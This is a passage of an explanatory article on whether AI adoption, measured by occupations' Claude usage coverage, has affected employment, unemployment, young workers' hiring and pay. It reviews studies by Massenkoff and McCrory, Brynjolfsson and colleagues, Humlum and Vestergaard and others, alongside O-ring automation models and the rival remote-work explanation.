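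The relationship is slight. An occupation with 74.5% coverage, the figure for computer programmers, would be expected to grow about 4.5 percentage points less over ten years than one with zero coverage. Even if higher coverage caused the slower growth, closing the 61-point gap between theoretical and actual coverage in computer work would reduce growth by less than 4 points over a decade. Individual occupations also depart from the pattern. According to TechInformed, BLS expects employment to fall by 6% for programmers and 5% for customer service representatives, but to grow by 7% for medical records specialists, who have 66.7% coverage.

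Massenkoff and McCrory take the link with BLS projections as some validation of their measure, but it is weak evidence because the projections may be wrong. They note that past BLS projections usually got the direction right but added little to a simple extension of past trends. Coverage may match the new projections mainly because people use Claude for work in occupations that were already growing slowly. BLS also takes AI into account, for example by warning that AI tools for medical coding may affect demand for medical records specialists. Its analysts and Anthropic's economists could therefore agree because they share expectations about AI.

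The link also depends on who uses Claude. Yin and Ogut rebuilt the measure and reweighted occupations to match US employment, which cut the difference in projected growth from 0.70 to 0.38 points for each standard deviation of exposure. With actual employment from 2015 to 2024 instead of projections, the same correction shrank the estimated effect by 93%, leaving it indistinguishable from zero. Coverage may be less sensitive to the correction because it depends less on how many conversations each occupation generates.

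### The unemployment test

Massenkoff and McCrory chose unemployment as their main outcome because an unemployed person wants a job and has not found one. A fall in job advertisements is more ambiguous, since openings in a related occupation may offset it. They used the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey of households that records unemployed people's last jobs.

The study compared the quarter of workers with the highest coverage with the 30% who have none. It used a difference-in-differences test, which subtracts the change in one group's unemployment rate since ChatGPT's release from the change in the other's, so the effect of a recession that hits both groups equally cancels out. The high-coverage group's unemployment rate rose very slightly more, but the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

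Unemployment in the high-coverage group was flat or fell relative to the other group at every cutoff the study used to define high coverage, from the median to the 95th percentile. Data on unemployment insurance claims showed no clear effect either. McCrory repeated the analysis with newer data in July 2026 and again found no relative rise in unemployment, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in the business magazine *Fortune*.

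The test could detect a difference in unemployment of about 1 percentage point, which is enough to rule out very large job losses. If employers had laid off every worker in the top 10% by coverage, unemployment in the top quarter would have risen from 3% to 43%. The test would also have detected a white-collar version of the 2007–2009 recession, which would have raised the group's rate from 3% to 6%. But a quarter of US workers is roughly 40 million people, so AI could have put several hundred thousand of them out of work without the test detecting it.

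A recent effect would be harder to find because Massenkoff and McCrory measured coverage in late 2025 but averaged the change in unemployment over the period since late 2022, when hardly anyone used LLMs at work. If unemployment had risen by 1.5 points in only the last of three years, the average would be 0.5 points, which is too small to detect. But they plotted the rates over time and saw no late divergence, which makes a large recent effect unlikely.

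Some harm would not appear as unemployment. A laid-off programmer who takes a job in a bar counts as employed, and one who stops looking for work is no longer counted in the labor force.

### Fewer first jobs

Young people who can't find a first job are especially easy to miss, because they have no previous occupation for the survey to record. Massenkoff and McCrory looked at them separately, partly because *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) had found a 6% to 16% fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations. The 6% estimate is based on the assumption that employment would otherwise have stayed flat, and the 16% estimate comes from comparing similar workers in different occupations at the same firm.

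Unemployment among young workers in high-coverage occupations was flat. The survey interviews the same people in successive months, so Massenkoff and McCrory also counted how many 22- to 25-year-olds started a new job. About 2% a month started a job in an occupation with zero coverage, and that rate held steady. From 2024, the rate for high-coverage occupations fell by about half a percentage point.

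After ChatGPT's release, young workers' job-finding rate in high-coverage occupations averaged 14% below its 2022 level. The drop is barely statistically significant, and workers over 25 show no such drop. Because the study tested several outcomes and age groups, one borderline result could easily be due to chance. The result is somewhat more credible because the payroll study had already pointed to young workers.

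Anthropic corrected the chart of these job starts on March 8. Its labels had been swapped, so it appeared to show young people's entry falling in jobs like cooking and bartending and holding steady in jobs like programming. The corrected chart matches the study's text.

Even if hiring has really fallen, AI may not have left these young people without work. They may have stayed in their existing jobs, found different ones or returned to school. Surveys also record job changes less reliably than employment, because a job described slightly differently from one survey to the next can be mistaken for a new one.

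### Why partial coverage may cost no jobs

When the tasks in a job depend on one another, AI can cover a quarter of the job without removing the need for a quarter of the workers, as Gans and Goldfarb (2026) show in *O-Ring Automation*. Their model is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In it, the value of the work is the product of the quality of every task, so one badly done task lowers the value of the others.

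The newsletter aleximas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, works through the mathematics. A simple example has a worker with eight hours and four tasks, where the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it. With two hours for each task, output is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. If AI takes over one task at the same quality of 2, the worker has 2.67 hours for each of the others, and output becomes

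2 × 2.67 × 2.67 × 2.67 ≈ 38.

| Tasks done by AI | Worker's hours per remaining task | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 16 |
| 1 | 2.67 | 38 |
| 2 | 4 | 64 |
| 3 | 8 | 64 |
| 4 | No worker | 16 |

AI makes this worker more valuable until it can do the last task well enough. With three tasks automated, the firm gets 64 units with the worker and 16 without. The firm will keep the worker as long as the extra 48 units are worth more than the wage. If AI improved enough to do the fourth task at a quality of 8, the worker would add nothing.

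The gains are exaggerated, because few people write a report four times as well in eight hours as in two. But output can rise even when AI does worse work than the person did. In the example, output would still increase slightly if AI did the first task at a quality of 0.85 instead of 2, because the worker would have more time for the other tasks.

Massenkoff and McCrory cite this model as a reason to expect employment effects only once every task has some AI use. That conclusion also depends on customers buying more. A worker who produces 38 units instead of 16 does the work of 2.4 people, so the firm would need only 42% of its staff if demand stayed the same. Partial automation can therefore eliminate many jobs in a field where lower prices attract few new customers.

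Under the model, average coverage is a poor guide to when jobs will disappear. Lichtenberg reports McCrory's observation that Claude does not handle all the tasks of any occupation in O\*NET. Coverage could rise for years with little effect on employment, and then employers could cut jobs quickly once AI can do the last few tasks. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about steps in a process. It argues that automating one step is much more beneficial if AI can also do the neighboring steps, so companies may automate a whole chain at once.

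Jobs with few distinct tasks should be at risk first, because a company saves the whole wage only when it automates every task. By this reasoning, data entry keyers, whose coverage comes largely from a single task, look more vulnerable than programmers, although programmers have higher coverage. Truck drivers may be vulnerable too if autonomous trucks become reliable, even though LLMs can do almost none of their work.

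Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, tested a related idea with data on companies' AI use from 2010 to 2023. When an occupation's average exposure was one standard deviation higher, its share of employment within a firm fell by about 14.5% over five years. When exposure was one standard deviation more concentrated in a few tasks, the share rose by about 7.5%. For example, an automatic expense-reporting system frees an employee for other work, whereas a customer service chatbot affects nearly everything a representative does. Firms that adopted AI also grew faster, which offset much of the remaining loss. The data largely predate LLMs, but they suggest that a coverage score should be paired with a measure of how evenly AI use is spread over the job.

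### Which tasks are left

What happens to a job can also depend on how much expertise its remaining tasks require. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, compare two kinds of clerk whose routine work computers took over. Accounting clerks lost simple bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving, so fewer people were qualified for the job and pay rose. Inventory clerks lost the more skilled parts, such as checking prices and compiling inventories, and kept the counting and stocking, so more people could do the job and pay fell.

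| Occupation | Workers in 1980 (millions) | Workers in 2018 (millions) | Real hourly pay in 1980 | Real hourly pay in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 | 1.11 | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 | 1.48 | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson find the same pattern across 303 occupations. The two clerks could have had identical coverage scores, since coverage does not distinguish between expert and routine tasks. In customer service, if AI answers the easy questions and leaves the difficult complaints to people, there may be fewer representatives with better pay. But the number of jobs could grow while pay falls if AI solves the difficult problems and people only read out the answers. A test that measures only employment would miss that fall in pay.

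### Young workers in the payroll data

The strongest evidence of an effect still concerns young workers. In their August 2026 revision, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payroll records from ADP covering millions of US workers through June 2026. They found no widespread job displacement, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

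The 19% is a shortfall in young people's employment relative to less exposed occupations, not the share of young people who lost their jobs. If employment in both groups started at 100 and grew to 110 in the less exposed occupations, a 19% shortfall would put the exposed occupations at 89, a fall of 11%. According to 冷眸 (2026) in *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”*, an article on 虎嗅网, most of the shortfall comes from reduced hiring, not layoffs. The gap was 15% in July 2025 on the same measure. That is the right figure to compare with the 19% when judging how much the gap has grown, because the 16% in the 2025 paper also controls for what was happening at each firm.

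The revised paper gives several reasons for caution. The gap shrinks after the researchers control for education, and some of it opened before generative AI was widely used. It is larger in ADP's data than in some national surveys. The results also became more sensitive to the choice of statistical model once the researchers accounted for changes in each firm's overall hiring.

In the 2025 version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the decline in employment was concentrated in occupations where AI automates work, rather than those where it helps workers. This supports Massenkoff and McCrory's decision to give automated use more weight in their measure, though it doesn't show that double is the right weight.

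### Danish firms that adopted AI

Exposed occupations can lose young workers for reasons unrelated to AI, so a better test compares employers that use AI with employers that don't. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in late 2024 and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. The workers came from 11 highly exposed occupations, including software development, customer support and law.

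Workers who had adopted chatbots saw no change in earnings or hours compared with those who had not, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%. This held even for people who used chatbots every day or reported large productivity gains.

Humlum and Vestergaard also found that early-career employment in exposed occupations declined in Denmark, as in the US. But hiring, layoffs and employment of young people changed no differently at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at other workplaces. This is serious evidence against the view that AI adoption caused the decline, at least in Denmark and up to 2024.

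This evidence does not settle the question for 2026, since its records end in December 2024, before companies made wide use of AI agents. The comparison group was also using AI, since about 40% of workers had tried chatbots at work even where the employer offered no encouragement, tools or training. A company may also hire fewer juniors before it adopts AI, because it expects AI to do their work soon.

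Evidence from US firms is harder to interpret. Steele and Cruz describe a study by the financial company Ramp and the data firm Revelio Labs in which the firms that spent the most on AI increased headcount by 10.2% in two years, mostly in entry-level roles. They spent only about $33 a month per employee on AI, which seems too little to cause so much growth. Growing firms probably buy more software of every kind. Anthropic, by contrast, reported that AI agents had reduced its own entry-level hiring.

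### The remote-work explanation

Remote work could explain some of the same pattern. Junior employees are harder to train remotely, so companies that moved to remote work may prefer people who already know the job. Steele and Cruz cite research by Lambert and Schindler on job postings and new hires in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025, which found that remote work explains the fall in entry-level hiring better than AI does.

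The two explanations are hard to separate because most jobs that people can do from home are also jobs that LLMs can help with. These two traits had a correlation of 0.7 in that research. Remote work may also make AI easier to adopt, since a company that has written down its procedures for remote workers has done part of the preparation for using AI. Controlling for remote work could then remove some of AI's real effect.

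Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in 2025 that their results held when they excluded occupations suited to remote work. This is evidence that remote work doesn't fully explain the results, but later doubts about model choice weaken that evidence.

Newer evidence comes from recent graduates, whose unemployment rate reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years, according to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined June to August 2026, when a new class was looking for work. They found no spike in unemployment compared with earlier summers and no significant rise relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. The results were similar when they included people who wanted a job but were not actively looking. They found some evidence that unemployment rose more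 in occupations where remote work was available.

### Does low coverage explain the small effects?

Low coverage could explain the small effects on employment, but the evidence does not show that it does. If it did, the effects should grow as coverage rises, but Massenkoff and McCrory found no relative rise in unemployment even among the 5% of workers with the highest coverage. This doesn't rule out the explanation, because AI use can be shallow even where coverage is high.

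A rough calculation suggests that low use alone doesn't explain why unemployment hasn't risen more. Workers in computer occupations may regularly use AI for tasks that take up about 21% of their time. The Penn Wharton Budget Model estimates that current tools save an average of a quarter of the time spent on a task. At that rate, AI would free about 5% of the group's hours. If employers had turned all of that into layoffs, unemployment among computer workers could have risen by several percentage points. The 5% is probably too high, since people don't use AI every time they do these tasks, but some of the time saved must be going to something other than layoffs.

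In the Danish survey, 85% of chatbot users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks in their job. This fits the O-ring model, in which workers give more attention to the tasks AI can't do, though the survey doesn't show whether the extra attention improved their work.

A second measurement of coverage would allow a much better test. Researchers could check whether employment and pay fell most in the occupations where coverage had risen most, and whether the pattern held among jobs equally suited to remote work. If coverage rose sharply and employment did not change, low coverage could no longer explain the small effects.
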